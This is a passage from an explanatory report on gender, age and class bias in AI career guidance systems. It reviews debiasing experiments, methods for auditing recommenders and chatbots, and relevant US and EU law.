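These figures come from 284 people choosing among 100 courses, so the methods could rank differently on a large job board. For recommenders built on language models, *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) reports smaller differences between men and women and better accuracy when the prompt does not mention gender. However, that test used film ratings, and a bad film recommendation does less harm than bad career guidance.

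All the career and course methods here except word replacement require data on the sex of the people in the training data, even though the aim is to make sex matter less. A developer could subtract an average difference between social classes in the same way, but only with data on people's backgrounds, which most systems lack.

### Three majors for each of 202 students

In *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* (2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether users like a debiased system as much as the original when the two are about equally accurate. They asked 202 students at a university in Maryland how they felt about 48 well-known things, such as *The Lord of the Rings*, and a recommender trained on data from 16,619 Facebook users suggested three majors to each student.

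Most students were randomly assigned one of two versions of the recommender. One was trained only on Facebook users of the student's own sex. The other, the debiased version, was trained on both sexes and used the subtraction step from 2020, without the fairness penalty. The few students who gave no sex or were non-binary always got the debiased version. Students said whether they would consider each major as a possible future career. A "yes" counted as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

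The average was 0.372 for suggestions learned from the student's own sex and 0.279 for debiased ones, a statistically significant difference of about one extra "yes" for every three or four students. Wang and colleagues concluded that participants preferred the biased system, and that debiasing an algorithm is not enough without also addressing people's bias.

### Is that a preference for bias?

Each student saw only one version, so none of them compared the two. The lists also differed in important ways besides bias, so we can't conclude that the students preferred bias.

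The debiased version's score also left out how common a major is. The Facebook data contained 1,380 majors, including "Defense Against the Dark Arts", so ignoring popularity can push obscure subjects up the list. Students may have been less willing to consider these majors because they had hardly heard of them. Krause and colleagues make the same criticism and add that the two versions were trained on different amounts of data.

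Neither version was good at personal recommendations either. *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, Wang and colleagues' longer 2023 account of the experiment, gives accuracy scores for the top three suggestions, averaged over 25 random splits of the data. A score of 1 means the right major always comes first. The own-sex version scored 0.0016 and the debiased version 0.0024. Ranking 1,380 majors at random would score about 0.0015, if each person has one major. The students were therefore mostly reacting to how attractive the majors were in general, not to how well the suggestions were tailored to them.

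Almost half of the students were seniors or graduate students, and only 18.3 per cent were still open to suggestions about their major. For the others, a "yes" may often have meant that the system had named something close to what they already studied. A system trained on men is more likely to suggest a major close to his own to a male engineering student, whatever he thinks of women's subjects.

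Another possible objection is that the debiasing had little effect, but it did change the students' lists. The debiased version suggested computer science about equally often to both sexes, whereas the own-sex version suggested it only to men. In the 2022 account, the measure of unfairness fell by only 2 per cent, from 1.1445 to 1.1188, on a single split of the data. In the 2023 account, it fell by 18 per cent over 25 splits, from 1.4524 to 1.1888, and by 38 per cent for the suggestions that the students actually received, from 3.5833 to 2.2083. The measure is flawed, however, because shrinking every score would improve it without changing anyone's list.

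The best evidence for a preference for bias is that students were less willing to consider majors they thought the other sex dominated. Their willingness score was 0.23 for these majors, compared with 0.364 for majors they associated with their own sex and 0.342 for majors where they didn't know which sex dominated. The aversion came almost entirely from men, who scored 0.145 for "female" majors and 0.467 for "male" ones.

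However, this aversion is too small to explain the result. Majors that students associated with the other sex made up 25 per cent of the debiased suggestions and 15 per cent of the others. Replacing a tenth of the suggestions with ones that score 0.134 lower reduces the average by about 0.013, but the gap is 0.093. Even if men had received all these additional suggestions, the reduction would be only about 0.032. Most of the gap therefore seems to have another cause, and the missing popularity term is the obvious candidate.

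### The German experiment

Krause and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fairer comparison. Both versions used the same model and data, and differed only in whether the gender terms were switched on. They recruited German speakers online and analysed 762 responses, split almost evenly between men and women. Each person chose ten times among four courses, then rated five suggestions from a part of the catalogue they had not yet seen.

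On average, people again rated the uncorrected suggestions higher, but only women showed a significant preference. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations among women and almost none among men. In the earlier Maryland study, men avoided subjects associated with the other sex. Krause and colleagues say that their study confirms the earlier one. Their average result does, but it does not support the earlier explanation, because this time the preference appeared among women rather than men.

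The German result could have arisen without prejudice. Women made up 74 per cent of the people whose choices trained the model, so it probably predicted women's tastes better than men's, and debiasing could reduce its accuracy more for women. The courses were also for leisure and personal development as much as for work. When offered a course on baking a vegan Black Forest cake, 38 per cent of women and 9 per cent of men chose it. A debiased model moves that course down women's lists, and many women who like baking will find the new list worse.

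This is a weaker objection to debiasing career advice than it may seem. Most people can tell from a baking class's title whether they would enjoy it. A seventeen-year-old's first reaction to "electrical engineer" is a much less reliable sign of whether she would enjoy the work, and guidance is partly meant to get her to look further.

### Asking about skills and personality

A developer can ask people different questions instead of correcting a model. Balanced interest items change the questions but still measure interests, while a team presenting in April 2026 matched people to occupations on traits other than interests.

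In *Rethinking STEM Career Guidance*, 758 American adults completed an assessment of their interests, work values, knowledge, skills and personality. The researchers compared each of the five profiles with O\*NET's data on occupations and counted a correlation of at least 0.20 as a good fit. For several STEM occupations, matching on skills or personality suggested the job to a larger share of women than matching on interests or knowledge.

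The published summary doesn't give the size of the increase. It also matters how the rest of the women's lists changed. A fixed cut-off of 0.20 is easier to reach on some traits than on others. If most people's personalities correlate with most occupations at 0.20 or higher, women will get more suggestions in engineering, but also more in nursing, teaching and sales, and engineering may be no nearer the top of their lists. The cut-off is also low, since 0.20 is the average fit Hanna and colleagues found between American employees' interests and their jobs.

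A more equal list is less useful if it predicts career outcomes less accurately. *How well do career fit tests work?* (2024), a Michigan State University report on a comparison of the same five kinds of fit, says that interests were the best predictor of job satisfaction, while skills and knowledge were the best predictors of income. Personality was generally a weaker predictor of how people's careers turned out. Replacing interests with personality would therefore discard the best guide to whether someone will enjoy the work.

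Using skills alongside interests looks more promising than replacing interests with skills. A woman with strong problem-solving skills and a moderate interest in machines could see engineering on her list, with the reason it was recommended. This depends on measuring skills well. If people rate their own skills, the results will partly reflect their confidence, and Wang and colleagues cite research in which women were less confident than men about mathematics.

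### May guidance nudge?

A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented while leaving every option open. Wang and colleagues responded to their results by calling for technology that would nudge or persuade users to accept debiased suggestions. One of their examples is a system that convinces a girl that computer science can be rewarding and friendly to women.

The usual defence of nudging is that no list is neutral, because something has to come first and people pay more attention to it. A system that puts nursing at the top for women because other women chose it is already steering them. On this view, moving a less expected occupation up the list replaces one influence with another.

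That is a good argument for changing the order but a weaker one for persuasion, because someone who avoids an occupation may have sound reasons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an unbiased person might make a conventional choice because they expect discrimination at work. If a system talks a student out of this worry without knowing what employers near her are like, it puts her career at risk rather than its developer's.

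In a follow-up survey, 20 of the students rated ways of making debiased suggestions more acceptable, from 1 to 5:

| What the system would do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain bias and fairness | 4.20 |
| Suggest the subject as a minor or an addition to the current major | 4.10 |
| Describe personal benefits, such as pay | 3.85 |
| Describe benefits to society | 3.50 |
| Tell success stories about people of the student's sex | 3.30 |
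| Show that the actual imbalance is smaller than the student thought | 3.25 |

A student can use information about pay and the real share of women in an occupation, and a minor lets her try a subject without giving up her major. The survey's example of a benefit to society was that more women in science and technology could add $12 trillion to the world economy. That may be a reason for a government to fund courses, but it doesn't help a student judge whether she would like them. One participant disliked the success stories because they make the underrepresented group look like an anomaly.

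People may not be persuaded by the things they say will persuade them. Explaining bias came first in the survey, but when Krause and colleagues showed half their participants a short explanation, it had no significant effect on the ratings. A longer or clearer text might have worked better. The researchers also told everyone in this half that the suggestions were free of gender stereotypes, although half of those participants were getting the uncorrected version. Researchers can justify this in a study of courses that nobody has to take, but a public guidance service could not mislead its users in this way.

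Career guidance can reasonably change which occupations people notice, but it should not hide why it shows them. It can place some less expected occupations near the top if it labels them as less expected. If a student says no to them, the system should accept the answer instead of trying a more persuasive message.

### From accepting a suggestion to choosing a career

Average acceptance is also a poor measure of success if the aim is to widen people's options, because a less popular system can still lead more people to consider an unusual choice. Suppose that students in the Maryland experiment accepted majors associated with the other sex at the same rate, 0.23, whichever version they used. They would then accept about 37 of every 100 suggestions from the own-sex version, including three or four associated with the other sex. They would accept 28 of every 100 from the debiased version,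 including about six associated with the other sex.

Considering a major requires no commitment, though, and neither experiment followed anyone to enrolment. Krause and colleagues point out that people may choose differently when a course takes years and affects how others see them. Participants may also have wanted to appear unbiased, which would make real choices more conventional than the ratings suggest.

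Suggestions can change behaviour outside the laboratory, as they did when Le Barbanchon and colleagues tested their recommender on a Swedish job board. Presentation can also affect beliefs. Krause and colleagues describe a study by Kay and colleagues in which the mix of men and women in image search results influenced people's estimates of how many men and women do a job. But neither study tested whether a debiased list leads girls into engineering or boys into nursing.

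To find that out, a guidance service could randomly assign school pupils who have not yet chosen a course to receive one of the two lists, then record what they enrol in and whether they finish. It would also have to ask them a few years later whether they are glad they chose that course, because having more female engineering students would be a poor result if many of them wished they had done something else.

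## How is a career guidance system audited?

An audit examines a career guidance system's questions, data and suggestions. This is quicker than following school pupils until they have enrolled, graduated and worked for a few years, which takes most of a decade. The table lists seven checks in a sensible order, since the early ones affect how to read the later ones.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Who can run it |
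|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State what the suggestions are for | A fairness measure that doesn't suit the service | Any actual bias | The service and its users |
| 2. Compare respondents with the people served | Groups with few or unusual respondents | Past barriers that the data record accurately | The developer; outsiders only from published figures |
| 3. Test items for differential functioning | Questions that people with the same interest answer differently | A slant that all the questions share | The developer, or anyone who gives the questionnaire to a new sample |
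| 4. Flip the label | Direct use of sex, age or class | Proxies | Anyone who can create profiles |
| 5. Compare paired profiles with realistic proxies | Effects of hobbies, schools or career breaks | Proxies that nobody thought to vary | Anyone who can create profiles |
| 6. Compare real users' suggestions | The total difference between groups | Its cause | The system's owner; outsiders only with donated data |
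| 7. Repeat after each change | New or returning differences | Whatever the repeated checks miss | Whoever ran them before |

### Before testing any suggestions

As the solicitor example showed, the right comparison depends on what the service is for. The auditor should choose the comparison first and write down how large a difference would count as a problem. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to pick a measure that the system happens to pass. For example, the technician model was perfectly calibrated even though it never suggested the job to a woman.

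Rodríguez Garzón (2024), in *Diskriminierung durch IT in der Berufsorientierung?*, audited BERUFE Entdecker, an interest test that the German employment agency offered young people from 2014 to 2021. Her standard was a German rule that public guidance must not steer people into occupations by sex. She compared the 497 occupations the test could recommend with official lists, checking, for instance, the balance between mostly male and mostly female occupations. She found bias in the data about occupations but none in the algorithm.

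Her audit covered the catalogue of occupations, which can skew the suggestions before anyone answers a question. A comparison of respondents leaves this out. The audit also required little privileged access, because she worked from the web application's data files and JavaScript code. JavaScript usually runs in the user's browser, so outsiders can often read it, unlike a model that runs on a company's own servers.

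The auditor compares the respondents' sex, age, education and, if possible, class with those of the people who use the service. The Strong inventory's all-adult reference sample, for example, would be a poor match for a school. A group can have too few respondents even when the percentages match. If 2 per cent of users and 2 per cent of 1,000 respondents are working-class women over 50, the system has data on only 20 such women.

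### Do people with the same interest give the same answer?

To test an item for differential functioning, the auditor estimates each person's interest from the other items on the scale and then fits a regression:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × interest + c × woman + d × interest × woman

If c is not zero, women and men with the same estimated interest answer differently. If d is not zero, the size of the difference depends on how interested they are. Suppose that among people who like four of the other seven mechanical activities, 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women say they would like to repair a hot rod. The odds of saying so are 1.5 for men and 0.67 for women, so c is about −0.81 if the gap is the same at every level of interest.

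The regression can miss bias because it estimates a person's interest from their answers to the other seven items. If all eight items put women off equally, a woman who loves machines scores low on those seven too, so the regression compares her with less interested men and detects no bias. An auditor can partly address this by asking people what they pictured when they read each item, or by comparing their answers with what they enjoy after trying the activity.

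### What the meinBeruf.ch evaluation tested

The Swiss platform meinBeruf.ch tests users' personality, RIASEC interests, reasoning and skills. It then ranks more than 1,000 occupations by how well they match the user's test results and free-text answers. *Psychometric Evaluation of the AI-Based Career Matching Platform meinBeruf.ch* (Steppan, Jogho and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the platform with 914 users, who came from studies at two universities or found the website themselves. The article discloses that Steppan owns the platform and receives royalties from its algorithm.

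The researchers took real users' profiles, changed only the gender label and ran the ranking again. No occupation changed rank, as expected, because the algorithm never reads that field. The test is still worth running because it would catch a programmer's mistake or a third-party component that does read the field, but it can't show whether the ranking depends on proxies for gender.

In their other, more informative test, they trained two random forests for each of 39 branches of work to predict the platform's fit scores. One used 17 measures of personality, interests, reasoning and skills, and the other used the same measures plus gender. They compared R², the share of the variation in scores that each model explained. Adding gender changed R² by 0.011 on average, and by 0.051 for fashion, the largest increase.

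The small average is weak evidence on its own. Only 442 people completed the interest items, so if the forests needed all 17 measures, at most about 130 people were left to test them on. With so few people, a change of 0.011 could easily be noise, and the change for fashion might be too. If it is real, it could reflect information outside the 17 measures, such as free-text answers where a German job title reveals the person's sex.

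The forests test whether gender matters after allowing for traits, so they can't detect a difference in suggestions that arises because men and women differ in those traits. Men and women could therefore get different suggestions even if the result were exactly zero. For example, the sex-blind technician model scores people only on their answer about machines, so once you know that answer, knowing their sex doesn't help you predict the score. Men still get the suggestion three times as often as women.

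On meinBeruf.ch, men scored higher on Realistic interests and rated their mathematical and digital skills higher. Women scored higher on neuroticism, agreeableness, and social and environmental engagement. Steppan and colleagues argue that such differences are well documented and "should not be interpreted as algorithmic bias". They describe their results as evidence of procedural and technical fairness, but don't claim that every question measures the same thing in men and women. They think the platform can help by making gendered interests visible to counsellors and researchers.

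The reply is reasonable for interests, if guidance should follow what people say they like, but it is less convincing for self-rated skills. The mathematical and digital scale has only two questions and a reliability of 0.46, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent answers. Its scores still correlate at 0.38 with the platform's fit scores for science and technology. If women underrate their skills, as research cited earlier suggests for mathematics, technical work will rank lower on some women's lists than it should. The article also cites research finding that people's estimates of their abilities reflect their personality better than their abilities.

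The article doesn't report how often each branch appears among men's and women's top suggestions, which is the simplest missing figure. The researchers knew the gender of 821 users, so they could have calculated it for those who finished the tests. The article's fairness tests also don't cover age or class.

### Pairs that differ in more than a label

In the technician example, a model with no sex column still penalised people who had taken dance classes. A label-flip test would not detect this. An auditor could detect it by comparing two profiles that both list an interest in machines, one with dance classes and one without, because the model would suggest the technician job only for the profile without them.

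The auditor has to choose cues that real people have and keep everything relevant to the job equal. Two postcodes should be equally far from the vacancies, or the test will measure commuting distance. A profile with a career break should show as much experience as one without, unless the auditor wants to know the combined effect. Varying cues separately before combining them also helps, since a profile full of stereotypes may show a large effect that hardly any real user would experience.

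Some pairs of profiles should be identical, to measure how often the system shows them different vacancies anyway. The Chinese audit had no such pairs. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, call this rate the noise floor and recommend that every such audit report it. They also used more than one name per group, because an effect of the name Greg may not be an effect of being a man.

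### How many real users are enough?

To see what happens to the actual mix of people who use a service, the auditor compares the suggestions real users receive, because invented profiles can't show this. Preferably, the auditor does so both with and without adjusting for qualifications and stated wishes, as in the French audit.

Small samples make this unreliable. Suppose a system suggests an occupation to 20 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of another. An auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 20 per cent risk of missing the gap needs this many people in each group:

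n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

Two sexes, three age bands and two classes make twelve groups. At 1,100 people per group, the audit needs about 13,000 people, which is enough to compare any two groups chosen in advance. Comparing all 66 pairs, with a strict correction for the number of tests, would take about 2,500 people per group, or 30,000 in total. Groups are also rarely equal in size. If working-class men over 50 are 2 per cent of users, finding 1,100 of them means sampling 55,000 users.

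The meinBeruf.ch sample had about 519 women and 289 men. Even if all had finished the tests, the sample could reliably detect only gaps of about nine percentage points or more, such as 20 per cent against 29.

A service with few users can pool several years of data or compare only men with women. It should also publish the margin of error. In a group of 100 people, a rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points, so "no significant difference" may only mean that the sample was too small to detect one.

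Comparing the system with human advisers would also help, because they are the likely alternative. *Mit dem Vorhang zu mehr Chancengleichheit* ("With the curtain towards more equal opportunity"; Jedrzejczyk and Budzanowska-Drzewiecka, 2026) cites a study of school careers advice in which boys were more likely than girls to be recommended construction work, and a field experiment in which professionals giving career advice stressed work–life balance more to women than to men. A biased system may still be better than the advice it replaces, although it can repeat the same bias to far more people.

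### When nobody recorded sex, age or class

An auditor who lacks data on users' age, sex or class can ask users for it, link their records to another source or infer it. Each option reduces users' privacy.

**Asking** people about their age, sex or class gives the most direct answers, but they may fear that a reply will affect their suggestions. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to address this fear on recruitment platforms. An independent organisation asks the questions after people have received their results, and neither it nor the platform keeps the answers in readable form. Suppose the code for "woman under 27" is 3. The organisation's software picks a random number, say 58, gives the platform 61, keeps −58 and deletes the original answer. Neither party can work out the answer from its own number. A cryptographic procedure adds the two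 numbers without showing either party the sum, and releases only the totals for each group. People who decline to answer get a dummy code, so the platform can't tell who answered.

The researchers tried the calculations on a large European job platform, with 1.78 million applications from 687,638 candidates. A run took about 46 minutes. The trial showed that the method works at scale. It didn't show that people would trust it, because the platform simulated the independent organisation and used ages and genders that candidates had already volunteered. The oldest age band in the trial was "over 37", which groups a 38-year-old with a 60-year-old. An audit with those bands could easily miss bias against people near retirement.

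Voluntary answers can also bias an audit. If women who got poor suggestions are less likely to reply than women who got good ones, the gap between men and women will look smaller than it is. Auditors can partly check for this by comparing early replies with late ones, or by comparing the suggestions given to people who did and didn't answer.

**Linking** joins users' records to other data, such as a school's records or an official register. It doesn't depend on users replying to a survey, and it may be the only way to get a parent's income. But somebody has to hold identifiable information from both sources, and users may not expect a careers website to be connected with their family's tax records.

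**Inferring** requires no questions, but it creates a record of something people may have chosen not to reveal. It also introduces errors. Suppose a program guesses sex correctly 88 per cent of the time, men and women are equally common, and the mistakes are random. The group labelled "women" is then 12 per cent men, and vice versa:

measured gap = (0.88 − 0.12) × true gap = 0.76 × true gap

Random mistakes in guessing people's sex or class can make a gap of 5 points look like 3.8, so the auditor needs about 1,900 people per group instead of 1,100. Non-random mistakes can be worse. A program that guesses sex from interests will label many mechanically minded women as men. The measured gap in technical suggestions will then be too large, because the program has sorted people by the same traits that produce the suggestions. Guessing from first names avoids most of this problem for sex, but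 names are a poor guide to class.

### Ways to measure class

Kumar and colleagues' survey of fairness research shows that such audits are rare. Of the seven studies it includes on job recommenders, five tested for gender bias, and none mentions class or age.

| Measure | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Main earner's occupation when the person was about 14 | Works at any age, and most people can answer | Someone has to sort the job titles into classes |
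| Whether either parent has a degree | One short question | Means different things in different generations |
| Household income during childhood | Closest to what the family could afford | Children often don't know it, and adults may not remember |
| Average income or deprivation in the postcode | No question needed | Wrong for many individuals |

For most services, the best single question is probably about parents' occupation. Adding the question about degrees would distinguish the plumbing-firm owner's child from the translator's. For advice about unpaid internships or long courses, though, money matters most, and a question such as "could your family support you while you study?" may be more useful than either. The answer shows a constraint on the person, so the system could also use it to suggest grants.

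### Auditing a chatbot

An auditor can learn almost nothing from a single comparison of a chatbot's answers, because they vary from one run to the next. Young and Matthews cite an experiment in which a medical AI agent chose different actions in 8.7 per cent of pairs of identical prompts. For some decisions the figure was nearly 18 per cent. If a chatbot changes 18 of 100 career lists when the user's sex changes, the auditor has to know how many would have changed if the user's sex had stayed the same.

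An auditor should ask each question many times, in separate conversations. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) had most of its models invent 10,000 workers for each of 41 occupations, and sent every request separately so that a model could not balance one worker against the last. However, it used only one wording and acknowledges that another might have given different results. Ten thousand answers to one wording give a precise figure for that wording only. An auditor who can collect 1,100 answers per group would usually learn more from 50 wordings asked 22 times each.

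Variations in the wording of a prompt should not change what the user wants. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested university recommendations for students of different genders, nationalities and economic classes, using three versions of the prompt and repeating each ten times. One version added that the universities should be accessible from where the student lived. This is useful for testing whether a more specific request improves the advice, but it can't show whether the original result depended on the prompt's wording.

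The way an auditor signals sex or class can also affect the results. Young and Matthews cite research with 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. Users may also reveal who they are without stating it. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models' answers varied with signs of race, gender and age in how people wrote. In the paper's tests, models recommended higher salaries for women than for men.

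Born and colleagues found the opposite, and their two experiments are a good model for a chatbot audit. The experiments produced the 86,000 responses that Scripps News reported on. The first used 6,000 open-ended questions, modelled on those professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach. The imaginary users stated their gender, were 35 or 45 years old and worked in one of three occupations. The researchers extracted 139,151 mentions of things to negotiate, grouped similar ones with software and checked the groups by hand. Advice to women contained 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support.

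The researchers used the results to choose 25 terms for the second experiment and registered their predictions in advance. In 80,000 new requests, four models ranked these terms and suggested a salary for candidates identified by names and pronouns. The gap in suggested salaries was $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, about ten times the $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B, so an average across models would be a poor guide to either one.

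Answers chosen from a fixed list are easy to count, but they can only show differences that somebody thought to include. Open answers can reveal that a chatbot mentions childcare to women who never brought it up. An auditor could therefore first let the chatbot suggest occupations freely, code them by pay, training and share of women, and only then test a fixed list. The coders should not know whether an answer was for a man or a woman.

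The answer format can affect an audit's result. Young and Matthews describe a preregistered test of hiring, lending and medical decisions in which none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. Switching from rating to ranking had effects as large as changing the names. If a chatbot normally writes three paragraphs of advice, an audit should include some answers in that form.

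### After each model change

An audit's results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 language models, including some that differed only in whether the model reasoned before answering. They found no reliable differences between patients by race or sex. But the configurations varied widely in how often they gave the same reference patient the higher opioid dose, from 6 to 93 per cent of answers. Young and Matthews therefore recommend testing every configuration that a service uses.

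A guidance service should repeat its audit when it replaces the language model, retrains on new click data, rewrites the instructions or changes the list of occupations. Reusing the same test profiles makes versions easy to compare, and adding some new ones each time stops developers from tuning the system to a test they already know.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A service that runs one test a month at the usual 5 per cent significance level has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the system is perfectly fair. After a worrying result, the service should repeat the test with fresh data before changing anything, unless the harm is serious enough to withdraw the feature in the meantime.

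### What professional bodies ask for

Career guidance associations want their members to check for bias, but say little about how to do it. Under the ethical guidelines of the International Association for Educational and Vocational Guidance (IAEVG, 2025), practitioners should evaluate AI tools for effectiveness and suitability before using them, and monitor and challenge unfair bias afterwards. They should also explain the tools' limitations, including possible bias, and let clients decline to use the tools.

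The American National Career Development Association (NCDA) is slightly more specific. In its April 2025 *Framework for Ethical and Effective AI Use in Career Services*, it asks practitioners to look for discrimination by "examining AI-generated suggestions across clients/students", and to collect clients' reports of unfairness. O'Flaherty (2025), a member of the framework's taskforce, separately recommended that policymakers introduce regular algorithm audits. NACE, the American association of college careers offices and employers, puts more weight on choosing suitable vendors, publishing an AI policy and inviting feedback.

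More detailed guidance comes from recruitment. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the EU-funded FINDHR project produced an auditing framework that covers bias before, during and after a model's calculations. AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”* describes free software for checking recommendations and a separate protocol for monitoring systems already in use. A guidance service could adapt much of this, but recruitment tools choose people for a job, so the framework is unlikely to cover whether a list of occupations is too narrow. PR Newswire's *New National Coalition Launches to Advance Responsible Use of AI* (2026) reports that an American coalition of more than 80 organisations published its first report on AI career tools, "How Do We Know Whether These Tools Are Good?", in January 2026.

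An individual counsellor can't do what the NCDA asks with much precision. With 100 male and 100 female clients, she could reliably detect a difference in how often the system suggests an occupation only if the gap were about as large as 20 per cent of one group versus 38 per cent of the other. She can run a few paired questions before recommending a chatbot, and notice when it assumes that a client wants part-time work. For a more precise audit, associations would have to pool records from many offices, or vendors publish their suggestion rates by sex, age and class.

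## What does the law require of schools, employment services and developers?

Few laws mention career guidance. One exception, a 1970s American rule on school counselling tests, comes close to requiring an audit. Elsewhere, guidance systems fall under general laws on discrimination, artificial intelligence and personal data. The laws that apply depend partly on who uses the suggestions, so the same questionnaire can create duties for a school but hardly any for a website that pupils visit at home.

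### The American rule on counselling tests

The Education Department's Title IX rule on counselling, 34 CFR 106.36, bars schools and colleges that receive federal money from discriminating by sex in counselling students. They also may not give male and female students different materials, or use materials that "permit or require different treatment", unless the materials cover the same occupations and interest areas and the difference is essential to eliminate sex bias. CustomsMobile's *Counseling and use of appraisal and counseling materials* reproduces the rule as it stood in February 2026.

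The Strong's old separate forms for men and women would fail the first condition, because they scored people for different lists of occupations. Same-sex norms can meet that condition, but a school would struggle to meet the second by showing that they were essential, because ACT's own studies found that balanced questions predicted students' choices about as well as those norms did. The school could reply that even the balanced questions left a gap between men and women on Realistic interests.

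The rule also covers test results. If a test puts a substantially disproportionate number of one sex into a course of study or classification, the school must take whatever action is necessary to assure itself that discrimination in the test or its application is not the cause. FindLaw's *Counseling and use of appraisal and counseling materials* reproduces part of the Labor Department's nearly identical wording for education and training programmes that the department funds.

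If a test points 40 of 200 boys and 10 of 200 girls towards an engineering course, the school must find out why the numbers differ, but it doesn't have to equalise them. It could check whether boys and girls with similar interests answer the items differently, and whether counsellors give them the same advice for the same scores. A separate legal provision requires a similar check when one sex heavily outnumbers the other in a class, so a school can't avoid investigating by discarding its test results.

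The rule gives no figure for "substantially disproportionate". It also doesn't settle the old argument between Holland and ACT, since a school could find that the gap reflects pupils' stated interests and still not know whether the questions were fair. The school is responsible for the check, but the publisher usually has the necessary data, so a sensible school would ask for it before buying the test.

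The counselling rule still applies after a recent change to the Title IX regulations. *Education Department takes 2024 Title IX rule off the books* (Modan, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the Education Department formally removed the Biden administration's 2024 rule, which courts had already blocked. According to *Ed. Dept. Officially Kills Biden Rule That Added LGBTQ+ Protections* (Walsh, 2026), this reinstated the 2020 regulations, which include the counselling rule and had effectively applied since early 2025. However, in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal effects, so an investigation based on lopsided test results alone seems unlikely.

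### When is a suggestion discrimination?

European Union law bans sex discrimination (Directive 2006/54) and age discrimination (Directive 2000/78) in access to vocational guidance as well as in hiring. Both directives distinguish direct discrimination, which is treating someone less favourably because of their sex or age, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification.

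The sex-aware technician model discriminates directly because it recommends the job to a man who says he likes machines but not to a woman who gives the same answer. The developer can't defend this by showing that the model predicts careers more accurately, because the exceptions for direct sex discrimination are narrow.

The sex-blind model treats men and women who give the same answers alike, but it still suggests the job to far more men than women. If a court accepted that as a particular disadvantage, the developer would have to show that the practice had a legitimate aim and that the means were appropriate and necessary. Suggesting work that people would enjoy is a legitimate aim, and asking about machines seems an appropriate way to pursue it. The evidence on balanced questionnaires bears on whether those questions are necessary, because they are harder to defend if others predict satisfaction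 equally well with a smaller gap between men and women. The model that penalised people for having taken dance classes would be harder still to justify.

The directive allows even direct differences in treatment based on age if they are a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as a reasonable period of employment before retirement. Ranking a long course lower for a 62-year-old might be lawful, but hiding it from everyone over 45 would be difficult to defend.

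Discrimination can occur before anyone applies for a job. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cite the *Feryn* judgment of 2008, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's discriminatory statements about future recruits counted as discrimination even without a formal recruitment procedure. A list of career suggestions is less public than such a statement, but it can also affect who applies.

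### Two decisions on Meta's job advertisements

Two equality bodies applied this reasoning to an algorithm in 2025. In February, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex when it showed job advertisements to Facebook users in the Netherlands. In October, the French Defender of Rights found that Facebook's system for distributing job advertisements indirectly discriminated against users by sex.

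The campaign group Global Witness supplied the main evidence in both cases. It bought Facebook advertisements for real vacancies in occupations dominated by one sex and did not ask Facebook to favour men or women. Facebook's own figures showed that the audiences followed stereotypes, with mechanics' jobs shown mostly to men and jobs working with small children shown mostly to women.

This was a test of outputs, which an outsider can run without seeing the model. It couldn't show whether Facebook's system used the sex on a person's profile, inferred it from other behaviour or responded to the price of reaching women, the explanation Lambrecht and Tucker had proposed for an earlier case. That gap matters less for indirect discrimination, because the complainant has to establish an unequal effect, and the company then has to justify it.

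Neither decision is binding in the way a court judgment is, and Meta rejected the French findings. Both concern vacancies rather than career guidance. But they weaken one likely defence, that a company merely shows people what they tend to click on. A job board that learns from clicks could face the same complaint, and a complainant could copy the method with paired profiles.

### Which guidance tools are high-risk in the EU?

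The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended list, which doesn't mention career guidance by name. For education, the list includes systems intended to determine admission, assign people to institutions or assess the level of education someone can access. For employment, it includes systems for recruitment or selection, including those that place targeted job advertisements.

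The Commission had to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026 but released only a draft, in May. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the final version is due by the end of the year. The draft gives these examples:

| Tool | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Employment agency system that ranks candidates or suggests vacancies to jobseekers | Yes | It affects which vacancies people see and whom caseworkers refer |
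| Employment agency system that matches people with apprenticeships | Yes | It assigns training places |
| School system that decides whether a student should move to higher education or vocational training | Yes | It affects the level of education open to the student |
| Job advertisements targeted by age, background or online behaviour | Yes | They affect who learns of a vacancy |
| Platform that recommends degree programmes to secondary pupils from their preferences | No | It informs the pupil's own decision |
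| Vacancy finder that a jobseeker runs and only the jobseeker sees | No | It operates outside recruitment |

On this reading, an interest inventory that a teenager takes at home is not high-risk, and a chatbot that suggests occupations probably isn't either. The classification depends on whether an institution uses the result, not on how much the result influences the person. There is a case for that, since people can ignore a list of suggested occupations but not a rejected application, although a biased list may be harder to detect than a rejection.

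Several common arrangements fall between the examples. If a school has a whole class take an inventory and sends the reports to a counsellor, the pupils are choosing for themselves, but the counsellor may use the reports to recommend an academic or a vocational track. A public employment service might let jobseekers use a vacancy recommender without a caseworker, which resembles both the agency system in the first row and the vacancy finder in the last. A commercial job board is also a doubtful case, because it helps jobseekers search while employers pay to reach them.

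Some older inventories may not count as AI. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so it probably excludes programs that only add up answers by a rule people wrote.

### Minor tasks and profiling

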